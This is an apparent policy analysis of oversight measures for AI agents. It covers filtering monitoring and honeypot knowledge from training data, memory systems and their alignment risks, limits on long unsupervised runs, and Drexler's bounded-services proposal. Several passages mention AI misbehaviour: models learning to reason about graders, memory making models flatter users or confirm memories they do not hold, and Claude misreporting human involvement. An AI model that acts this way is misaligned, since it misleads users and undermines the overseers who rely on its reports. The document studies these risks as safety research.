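A developer could go further and remove text about AI oversight from the training data. Bengio and colleagues consider the choice of training data a powerful way to control models' capabilities and tendencies, but note that data collected from across the web is hard to curate.

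The best evidence on what models lose when knowledge is withheld comes from other subjects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes Deep Ignorance, an experiment that removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A follow-up by Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. This removed the unwanted ability with less damage to other abilities, and worked better in larger models. The filtered models could still learn to behave as their developers wanted.

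Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, expect their results to extend to text about AI alignment and evaluation, though they did not test this. Such text includes descriptions of honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that testers set up, and of methods for monitoring a model's reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment on text about how AI systems behave. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI improved models' alignment more than only filtering out discussion of misbehaving AI. But this result concerns how models tend to behave, and a developer might still want to filter out details of how it monitors them.

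None of these studies quantifies how much usefulness is lost by filtering out text about oversight. The damage would probably be concentrated in machine learning, AI safety research and computer security, where "honeypot" is also a standard term for a decoy system that attracts attackers. Token-level filtering should limit this damage, but a filtered model would still be poor at helping people build evaluations. Rathi and Radford suggest handling dangerous abilities by offering the public a filtered model and trusted users the full one. If a developer did the same with oversight knowledge and used the full model internally, it would avoid most of the damage to research, but its own agents would know the most about its monitoring.

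OpenAI's results also make the benefit of filtering uncertain, because it can remove descriptions of monitors but not the rewards in later training that favour reasoning about graders.

### Is situational awareness here to stay?

*Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay*, a short online essay, argues that developers cannot effectively reduce a model's situational awareness outside evaluations and a few other settings. A model can navigate its environment better when it knows more about it, so in most real uses developers face overwhelming pressure to supply as much context as possible.

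Models need relevant context, but more context is not always better. Opus 4 did much worse when Anthropic loaded every tool description in advance, and the instruction files that agents wrote for themselves raised costs without improving results. Anthropic's engineering blog describes the aim as finding the "optimal set of tokens".

The commercial pressure to supply context also applies mainly to working context. The essay's example is a person who loads an entire project and its history into Claude Code. That person doesn't have the developer's monitoring plans and would gain nothing by adding them. Commercial pressure is therefore a good reason to expect models to keep getting working context, but a weak reason to expect developers to share oversight knowledge with models other than their own internal agents.

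The essay's conclusion about oversight knowledge might still be right, but for a reason the essay doesn't give. Capability training may lead models to reason about oversight even if nobody tells them about it. The essay allows for exceptions, including evaluations and blind reviews that require withholding information. In those cases, a developer may have to make the test more realistic as well as withhold facts about it.

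Self-knowledge also helps models be honest, but for that they mostly need to know their tools and limits. If a user asks whether anyone reads the conversation, a model that doesn't know can say so and point to the privacy policy. If the developer monitored conversations but told the model otherwise, the model would repeat the falsehood to the user.

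## What products lose when models forget

A language model's weights don't change while people use it, so a new session starts from nothing unless software has stored text and gives it back to the model. Almost everything that companies sell as memory works this way. How much a product loses without memory depends largely on how hard the missing information is to find again. The billing agent can rebuild its list of finished tables by looking in the new database, but it can't look up the team's wish for small changes if the engineer only mentioned it in a chat.

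### How memory works now

Inside a single job, the main problem is a full context window. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, uses the example of an agent that reads eight research reviews, about 329,000 tokens in all. A model recalls details less reliably as this text piles up, and eventually it runs out of room. Developers have three remedies:

- *Clearing* replaces the results of old tool calls with short placeholders. By default it starts at 100,000 tokens and spares the three latest results. The model can still see that it opened a file, and can open it again.
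- *Compaction* replaces the whole conversation with a summary, by default at 150,000 tokens. It works on any kind of text, but the summary can lose a detail that turns out to matter later.
- *Note-taking* lets the model create, read, edit and delete files in a folder outside the context window. The model can return to them after a compaction or in a new session.

The same tool provides task notes if the customer's software empties the folder when the job ends, and user memory if it doesn't. Anthropic leaves the storage to the customer, so the customer decides which it provides.

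Chat assistants carry information between sessions in two main ways. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved individual facts during a conversation, usually because the user had asked it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls "dreaming", which goes through a user's past chats and writes down what seems useful without being asked. The version released in June 2026 keeps a prose profile up to date. When a trip ends, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

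Shared memory needs no new technique, only wider access to the same kind of store.

A developer could also update the weights after deployment to store what the model learns. Seth Herd writes in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that each update needs a training run before the model can use the new memory, and that training has sometimes damaged other abilities, though he thinks newer methods mostly prevent this. One commenter on his essay adds that OpenAI saves money by sending any request to any idle machine, which it could not do if each user's version of the model sat on particular machines. ChatGPT seems not to use personal weights. Another commenter points out that it either knows a fact from an earlier chat or doesn't, as one would expect if it looks up stored text.

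### Notes within a job

The best-known figures on task notes come from Anthropic, which sells the tools it tested. Its *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports an internal test of agents on complicated search tasks. Clearing old material improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and combining clearing with the note-taking tool improved it by 39%. If the baseline is 100, the agent scores 129 with clearing and 139 with both, so taking away the notes would lower the score by about 7%, and taking away both would lower it by 28%. Anthropic didn't report results for notes without clearing, so notes might help more on their own. It also didn't publish the tasks or the baseline score.

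In a 100-turn web search test, clearing also cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have run out of context. But clearing is a way of forgetting, so a developer worried about lasting memory has no reason to restrict it.

Independent tests suggest that notes help where information is hard to recover. *MemGym* (2026) compared agents with and without memory inside long tasks. On coding tasks, memory made almost no difference because the agent could reread its progress in the files. On customer-service conversations, where requests and promises pile up over many turns, a running summary raised the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, by 8.7 points. On repetitive web tasks the gain was 4.3 points, since a web page often doesn't show which items the agent has already handled.

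In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) tested software that automatically reminded a small open model of its latest finding, and saw no measurable difference on 98 coding tasks. Running the same task twice under the same conditions changed the outcome about one time in five. Many published gains from memory are a few points on a few dozen tasks, which is well within what this variation could produce.

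Agents also tend not to use the memory they have. Renor's agent could write its own notes but almost never did. In an experiment in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent was given a store of facts relevant to its task, tools for reading it, and explicit guidance to do so, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. Withholding notes from these agents would have removed something they barely used. The loss would be larger for models trained to take notes and consult them, and larger still on runs that last many hours.

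### Experience from earlier jobs

Coding agents are a good place to measure memory that lasts between jobs, because a project has a long history and tests can check each result. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, had an agent (Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash) work through a project's earlier tasks in order while a memory system stored what it learned, then attempt a later task. On 133 tasks that it had usually failed before, the agent solved 35.3% without memory and 38.1% to 41.6% with a memory system called A-Mem, depending on which earlier tasks it had seen. It therefore solved 7% to 15% fewer tasks without memory than with A-Mem.

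That net gain is what remained after subtracting a good number of failures that memory caused. When the history contained only related tasks, A-Mem turned failure into success in 11.4% of cases and success into failure in 6.3%. Adding unrelated tasks cut the net gain from about five points to under three. Chen and her co-authors trace most of the damage to agents that reused a memory without checking whether it fitted the new task. Memory also caused failures on some tasks that the agent normally solved. Even the best result, a gain of 6.3 points on the 133 hard tasks, comes to about 2.4 points over all 344 tasks, before subtracting those failures.

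In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) from Amazon and Yale tried to prevent such damage by controlling when the agent remembers. They reduced each finished job to a description of about 270 tokens, covering where the bug was, its cause, the fix and how the agent checked it. A new agent received the closest match at the start and could see the detailed record only once, after failing a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 27.6% of 99 bugs this way and 24.9% without memory, a difference that chance could explain. The savings were clearer, as costs fell 17% and average time fell from 11.9 minutes to 8.8. Ordinary summaries and full transcripts of earlier jobs did not raise the success rate, even when the researchers picked out the right job by hand. The same memory helped mid-level models but made the strongest ones worse.

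Outside coding, the effect of memory varies widely with the task. *Memory Tax* (2026) tested five ways of reusing past experience. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the best method raised the success rate from 52.2% to 76.1% but used about three times as many tokens as the agent without memory. On WebShop, a simulated online store, all five methods scored below the agent without memory and used roughly four times as many tokens or more.

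The strength of the model matters too. A separate paper with nearly the same title, *MemoryTax* (2026), compared giving a model the whole conversation with using memory systems that extract facts in advance. Mem0, a popular system of this kind, did better only with GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model. It did not with GPT-6 Luna or Claude Opus 5.5, and building its store cost more than the entire run with the full conversation. The test used a single conversation, so the evidence is weak, but it agrees with the Amazon result. Strong models seem to need less help deciding what to remember and more access to the original record.

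*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a limit to relying on the full record. Its jobs span several sessions, and later steps depend on earlier ones, such as buying a lens that fits a camera from a previous session. Overall, a small OpenAI model did about as well with its full history as with memory systems, and ran faster. But in long web searches, where the history of one step can exceed 120,000 tokens, the model succeeded 6% of the time with the full history and 28% with a simple keyword search over it.

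A developer that banned specially built memory systems would therefore lose little performance from strong models. The ban would also keep little information from an agent that could still search its old transcripts. Banning transcript search as well would reduce performance more on jobs that depend on earlier sessions. Companies that sell agents claim larger gains from memory than the benchmarks show. According to an article on Glasp, a web-highlighting service, the legal AI company Harvey reported roughly six times higher completion rates once its agents could carry workarounds from one session to the next. The figure is hard to interpret without details of the test, because an agent that kept failing on the same software quirk could improve that much by writing down one workaround.

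### User memory in ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the largest consumer product with memory. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, lists three goals for ChatGPT's memory: carry facts about the user forward, follow the user's preferences, and stay correct over time. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives most of the scores from OpenAI's own evaluations, and razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background* gives the 2025 score for preferences.

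| OpenAI's measure | Saved facts, 2024 | First version of dreaming, 2025 | New version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These scores measure how well memory works when a question depends on it, not how much more people value the product. If one question in twenty depended on an earlier chat, doubling the recall score from 41.5% to 82.8% would improve about two answers in a hundred. A study by He and colleagues found that agents with nearly perfect scores on a standard recall test did poorly on tasks where they had to act on what they remembered.

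OpenAI's examples show more clearly what users would lose. In one, an underwater photographer asks which part to buy so that the flash sets its own exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT explains the compatibility rules and leaves the user to apply them. With memory of the user's camera, housing and lights, it names a part, though the user could have got the same answer by adding a sentence to the question. In the other example, someone asks for an itinerary for a few free days in Singapore, and ChatGPT takes into account that they like wildlife photography, need strong air conditioning and dislike cramped seating. Few people would think to list all that in their request, so memory probably does more here than save a minute of typing.

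OpenAI calls memory "a critical part of the ChatGPT experience", but its announcement has no figures on whether people with memory stay longer or are more satisfied, or on how many switch it off. Users can turn off saved facts and references to past chats separately, so OpenAI presumably knows how many do. It could also measure memory's value directly by turning it off for a random group of users and counting how many come back. No such result seems to be public.

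OpenAI's choices suggest that it considers memory worth a real expense and a reason to subscribe. It gives paying subscribers more memory, and it extended dreaming to free accounts only after cutting the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth. User comments under Herd's essay are mixed. One user had noticed no clear big benefit from the 2025 version. Another had switched from ChatGPT to Claude and Mistral's Le Chat to support those companies, and missed the memory file. Two anecdotes from 2025 can't settle whether memory keeps customers, especially now that rival assistants also have memory and can import a user's history.

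### When memory makes a product worse

Memory can cause errors that a product without it couldn't make. In OpenAI's example, a user who has come home from Singapore asks for takeaway that is still open and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. A model with no memory would have had to ask where the user was. Even the new version fails about a quarter of OpenAI's tests of staying current.

Old information can do more harm when an agent acts on it. *Momento* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 161 tasks in simulated services such as reservations and orders, where each user had a history of earlier sessions. The most common failure was skipping a check. For example, agents often didn't look up a customer's current membership benefits, apparently because the history made them assume they already knew. The most reliable model completed 78% of tasks at least once in three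 attempts, but only 48% on all three. The study didn't run the agents without the history, so it doesn't show that memory did more harm than good.

Background memory harms privacy most, because the user no longer chooses what to save. Someone who asked about an illness may not expect the question to affect later answers. OpenAI lets users read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, users can also see which stored information shaped a particular answer, and delete it. But the summary is only a view of the memory. The Glasp article contrasts this with Anthropic's version of dreaming, which writes its conclusions to files that people can read and audit.

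Memory can also make a model flatter its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested whether context from real users made models agree too readily or mirror the user's opinions. Most models agreed more when given a profile of the user, and mirroring increased when the context contained more information about the user's views. Profiles did not increase agreement in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model writes poor profiles. User context did not increase flattery in GPT 5.1, so developers can probably train the problem away, at least in part.

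Turning off memory wouldn't remove the whole effect of a profile, because a long conversation can have the same effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a way to separate the possible causes by varying whether the profile matches the user and whether the chat history contains any personal material.

*OP-Bench* (2026) adds a type of flattery that only a product with memory can have, in which the model confirms a memory that isn't in its store. A user might say, "You remember I cleared this with my doctor", and the model agrees. Commercially, this may be worse than stale memory, because users notice when a product suggests a restaurant in the wrong country but may enjoy being agreed with. If so, some of the harm would show up as higher satisfaction and retention.

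### Herd's argument that memory will come and change alignment

Herd compares an AI agent without memory to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but most jobs have quirks, and a supervisor would have to add every one to the instructions. An agent that could learn from one remark, such as a warning that two fields often get swapped, would be much easier to manage. It also would not have to repeat reasoning it had already done. Herd concludes that agents with memory will have a large economic advantage, so developers will build them.

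Events since 2025 support the prediction that developers would add memory, as Claude Code and ChatGPT both now keep information between sessions. The claim of a large advantage has less support, because most measured gains on coding are small. Herd's analogy may also overstate the handicap. *Delivery, Not Storage* compares today's coding agent to a competent worker with amnesia who can read the project's wiki, and a person who could do that in a few seconds would be far more employable than Herd's patient.

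His second claim is that learning can change how an agent behaves while its basic goals stay the same. He gives the example of a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. Similarly, an agent might conclude that some AI systems count as people and save that conclusion. Its training to be helpful and honest towards people would then apply to those systems too, without any retraining. Herd doubts that a developer could block only the harmful lessons, because an agent uses the same process to learn where a company files its reports and how to hide an action.

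A commenter on Herd's essay argues that models need lasting changes to their weights to learn on the job, and that picking things up from text in the context window is a poor substitute. If that is right, today's memory is less valuable and less dangerous than Herd suggests, though its value and danger would both grow if companies began updating weights after deployment. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT, yet Herd's evidence of changed values is mostly anecdotal. He mentions conversations in which ChatGPT claims to be self-aware, and calls such early signals "noisy".

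Another objection is that the trained model still decides what to do with a note, so a well-aligned model would ignore a bad one. Herd agrees that aligning the underlying model still matters, but thinks current methods leave a gap. The coding experiments give his concern some support. Agents in *MemDev-Bench* acted on old lessons without checking that they applied, and agents in *Momento* trusted old facts about customers. Models that trust their own memory this much would probably also act on a harmful entry. But these were errors of fact and method, and neither study tested whether a model's values drift. Herd points out that researchers could test this now, before agents become competent, by letting agents with memory form beliefs in simulated text environments.

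### Where the value and the risk lie

Task notes and clearing old context give agents most of what they need to finish a long job, and a developer can delete the notes at the end without losing the gain. The remaining risk is that an agent could leave itself a harmful instruction during the job and follow it after a compaction. The notes are short enough for a person or another model to read.

User memory probably provides most of the value for consumers, though nobody has published an experiment measuring how much. It also causes nearly all the documented harm to users, through stale facts, lost privacy and flattery. Its alignment risk is that a bad belief persists, but only in one account, where the user may notice and correct it.

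One bad entry in shared memory can reach many copies of a model, and Redwood Research warns that bad values could spread this way. The public evidence that shared memory helps is also weaker than the evidence for memory kept within one customer's account. Project histories like those in *MemDev-Bench* can help one team without sharing anything between customers, and the gains from reusing other jobs' records have been small. A developer that kept memory within each customer's account would avoid much of the alignment risk and lose almost nothing that current measurements can detect. Updating the weights would be even harder to supervise than shared memory, because there would be no stored text to read.

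The form of the memory also affects oversight. The descriptions in *REM* average 270 tokens, while the transcripts behind them run from 55,000 to 170,000, so a reviewer could check hundreds of descriptions in the time it takes to read one transcript. But if strong models work best by searching full transcripts, developers will tend to choose the form that is harder to review. Requiring an agent to check a stored claim before acting on it would make either form safer and fix the most common error in the product tests.

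## How much value comes from long unsupervised work

Notes and a clear context window let an agent finish a long task. The value of letting it work alone depends on how large people's tasks are and how much of each task someone would have watched anyway. The best evidence on both comes from coding agents.

### Long tasks and long runs

The usual measure of task horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The billing agent does a two-day task in one evening, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things.

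A long run can also consist of many short tasks. An agent that checks every ten minutes whether a server is up may run for a month, though each check would take a person a minute. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could divide them among themselves.

Caps on run length and on task size therefore block different work. A two-hour limit on runs blocks the server check but allows a task that would take a person two days and a fast model 90 minutes. As models speed up, the same limit allows more work between reviews, so it becomes less useful to an overseer.

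### What models can do alone

METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its software, machine learning and security tasks, and takes their typical time as the length of each task. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes. One way to write such a curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

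Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model's 80% horizon at only four hours. Horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80% fit $\beta = 1$, which would mean about a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task.

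METR gave this warning because it had few long tasks. In January METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31 out of 228. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction of 60% or no reduction.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements for METR, using a new suite that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Press accounts, including *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), put the time horizon of the best models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one human working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations,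 its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

These horizons don't carry over to office work in general. METR's two-hour tasks are based on what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who knows the project. The domain matters even more. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for operating software through its visual interface are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software engineering. By that ratio, 16 hours of programming corresponds to about 10 to 24 minutes of visual interface work, although newer models may have narrowed the gap. A one-hour cap on task size would lose little value in that kind of work.

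### What users let them do

People give agents much less autonomy than these figures would allow. The most detailed public record is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which examines its coding agent, Claude Code, turn by turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling, and then rebounded with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

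Users let Claude act without asking permission more often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic thinks users move from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. Some of the shift may come from the default setting, which asks for approval until the user changes it.

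Claude also stopped itself, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

Anthropic separately sampled about a million tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on complex ones.

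Anthropic concludes from this that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users grant them. It notes that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas they would have jumped with each new model if only ability limited their length. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

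The comparison with METR's figures supports the claim less than it seems to. Anthropic sets a 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes against Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in an hour, so the most ambitious users were already close to the model's limit. The model also fails half the time on tasks at that limit, which is a good reason to supervise it. The typical user was far from the limit, but may only have had a small task.

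The data also cover only one company's models, and the turn lengths come only from interactive sessions. Faster models and helper agents working in parallel shorten turns even when users delegate more. Claude judged how complex the tasks were and whether a person was involved, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells the product, but its finding that experienced users stop approving each step supports the advice.

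### Later figures

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to do it. When Claude also did most of the planning, it took about 16 actions per turn, compared with eight when the user kept control of execution. Anthropic estimated from freelance job prices that the average session became 27% more valuable between October and April, so the work grew in value while people still directed it every few minutes. The study excludes sessions with no person present. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity, and they probably include many of the longest runs.

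Agents work far more inside AI laboratories than outside them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labour. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt, puts the figure at 5.7 per researcher by the autumn and reports that more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once.

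That total is not enough to work out how long any one agent ran. It comes to about 46 agent-hours a day, which is more than 11 hours each for four agents but under three hours each for sixteen. A cap on run length could therefore greatly reduce this work or barely affect it.

### What a cap blocks

Suppose a customer has 100 tasks, of which 90 are worth 1 each, nine are worth 10 each and one is worth 200, for a total of 380. A cap that blocks only the most valuable task affects 1% of the tasks but removes 53% of the value.

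That result assumes that the agent would certainly have finished the large job without the cap and could not finish it with the cap. Relaxing either assumption changes the loss a great deal.

| The largest job | Value without the cap | Loss from the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always finishes it, and the cap blocks it | 380 | 200 (53%) |
| The agent finishes it 35% of the time, and the cap blocks it | 250 | 70 (28%) |
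| The agent always finishes it, and under the cap a person must step in, which costs 20 | 380 | 20 (5%) |

The middle row shows why a cap loses more value as models improve, even if customers' jobs stay the same. The bottom row describes a cap on unsupervised time, under which the job still gets done because a person steps in or someone splits it into shorter jobs. Developers who discuss "limiting long horizons" could mean either kind of cap, and in this example one loses ten times as much value as the other.

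### Which distribution real use resembles

Anthropic's data on turn lengths allow a rough estimate of how much of Claude's working time in interactive coding goes to long turns. If the logarithm of turn length follows a bell curve, with a median of 45 seconds and one turn in a thousand above 45 minutes, then about 2.5% of turns last longer than ten minutes, and they take up about a quarter of the working time. Turns above 45 minutes take up about 4%. Working time is therefore concentrated in long turns, but much less so than in the invented example. It is only a rough measure of value, though, because an hour on a hard bug may be worth far more than an hour of small edits.

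Long sessions probably account for a larger share of revenue than of sessions. Business customers who rent models generally pay by the token, so a session that does a hundred times the work brings in roughly a hundred times the money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up to the September report, shows how uneven use can be. At list prices, the company's median researcher used \$2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, and the 90th percentile used \$23,000. But these researchers are heavy users who don't pay for the work themselves, and they may be running many short jobs at once. Developers don't seem to publish revenue by length of run, which would settle the question.

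On SWE-Lancer, a test made from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI saw no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success, so the valuable jobs may not be the ones models can't yet do. METR would have expected price to track hours of work and could not explain the result. On those jobs, either price is a poor guide to length or length is a poor guide to difficulty. If price doesn't track length, a cap on long tasks blocks less value than the invented example suggests.

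*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to measuring the value of autonomy itself. It matched AI usage records to the activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%, interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. A developer who kept the interactive agents but gave up the autonomous ones would go from 2.8 times the original number of commits to 2.4 times, a 14% loss. This is only a rough guide to the loss from capping how long AI models can work unsupervised, because an autonomous agent doesn't necessarily run for long.

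The loss in finished software is probably smaller. Releases rose by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, and on four app marketplaces Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They attribute this to the steps that people still do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity that low means that extra AI effort can hardly replace missing human effort. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, with equal weights chosen for illustration, output is

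$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $A$ is AI effort and $H$ is human effort, both starting at 1. Raising $A$ to 2.8 while $H$ stays at 1 raises output by 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

A cap on long unsupervised runs would lose little value if the runs only produce more code, because writing code is no longer what holds projects back. But if the runs let agents take over reviewing, testing and releasing, a cap would keep those steps as the bottleneck. We can't determine which is the case from data on past tools.

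The quality of the work also limits the value of long runs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her employer, Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. The two models named in the title lead Epoch's capability index.

### Research inside the laboratories

The strongest case that the value comes from long work is in AI research. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. On two-to-four-hour tasks, it rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI also asked its research staff how much they would give up rather than spend three months without the best coding agents. The median respondent would have parted with 30% of the team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Staff valued the agents highly, but the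 questions were hypothetical and did not concern long runs in particular.

Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the same company's data. He calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine. These lengths are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than benchmark trends imply. He thinks real research is messier than any test, and that forecasts of long autonomous work badly overstate what agents can do now.

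But 80% success is not the point at which delegation starts to pay. If a person needs $t$ hours for a job, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and checking the result takes $c$ hours, then delegating saves about

$$p\,t - c$$

hours. On a six-hour job with a 35% success rate and half an hour of checking, the saving is 1.6 hours. On a 15-minute job with an 80% success rate and three minutes of checking, it is nine minutes. The long job is worth more than ten of the short ones, even though it usually fails. If checking takes two hours instead, almost nothing remains. So long work pays early where software can test the result, and much later where someone has to judge it, which is also where METR found models weakest.

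Success depends on the kind of work as much as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Monitoring a training run takes a long time but consists of small tasks, like the server check. A limit on clock time would therefore restrict the work that agents do best, unless a fresh agent took over each shift, while a limit on task size would not.

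In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Requiring someone to check in during such a task would have changed little for those jobs. OpenAI also notes that the mix of tasks keeps changing, and its total running time is a poor measure of results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the science.

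According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI use accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. If so, losing AI help altogether would cut the pace from 2 times the earlier rate to about 1.2 times, a loss of 40%. A cap on long runs would cause only part of that loss, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and that fully autonomous work is not yet the main source of progress.

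Outsiders can't check these estimates well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that growth in computing does not.

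For ordinary customers, most of the present value would probably survive a cap that required a person to check in every hour or so. This is less certain inside laboratories, where agents already do some long jobs alone and staff value them highly. METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more there. If the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. A cap of one working week blocks little that the best models can do today, but by then it would block jobs of up to ten weeks that models could otherwise finish.

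## Doing long jobs with short-running systems

A limit on unsupervised work costs a developer much less if it can still sell the whole job. An engineer who wants a billing service moved by morning doesn't care whether one agent worked on it for six hours or twenty agents worked for a few minutes each. The developer could cut the job into short runs and check the work between them. It could also let the agent run all evening but train it only on short episodes, so that training never rewards a plan that takes hours to produce results. The first approach takes time for review, and the second may make the agent less capable, an effect researchers have measured only on small test problems.

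### Services or agents

Drexler (2019) made an early and detailed case for bounded work in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that very capable AI need not be one general agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Buyers want services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. Developers can therefore build many systems with bounded tasks, and developing new systems can itself be one of the services.

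Drexler's model case is translation, where the task ends once the text is translated. A translation system could know a great deal of chemistry and history without needing plans that extend beyond the document. Larger jobs would go to chains of such systems. In his example of engineering design, one component discusses the project with the customer, another turns the discussion into technical specifications, and others generate and test designs. People choose among the results, and Drexler counts their involvement as part of the value, because finding out what people want is part of designing something.

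The safety claim is based on the premise that time spent on anything but the task lowers a system's score, so strong optimisation should leave its components with "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The commercial claim is based on Drexler's expectation that competition would push people to hand over fast tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, but not strategic ones. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can pick one quickly.

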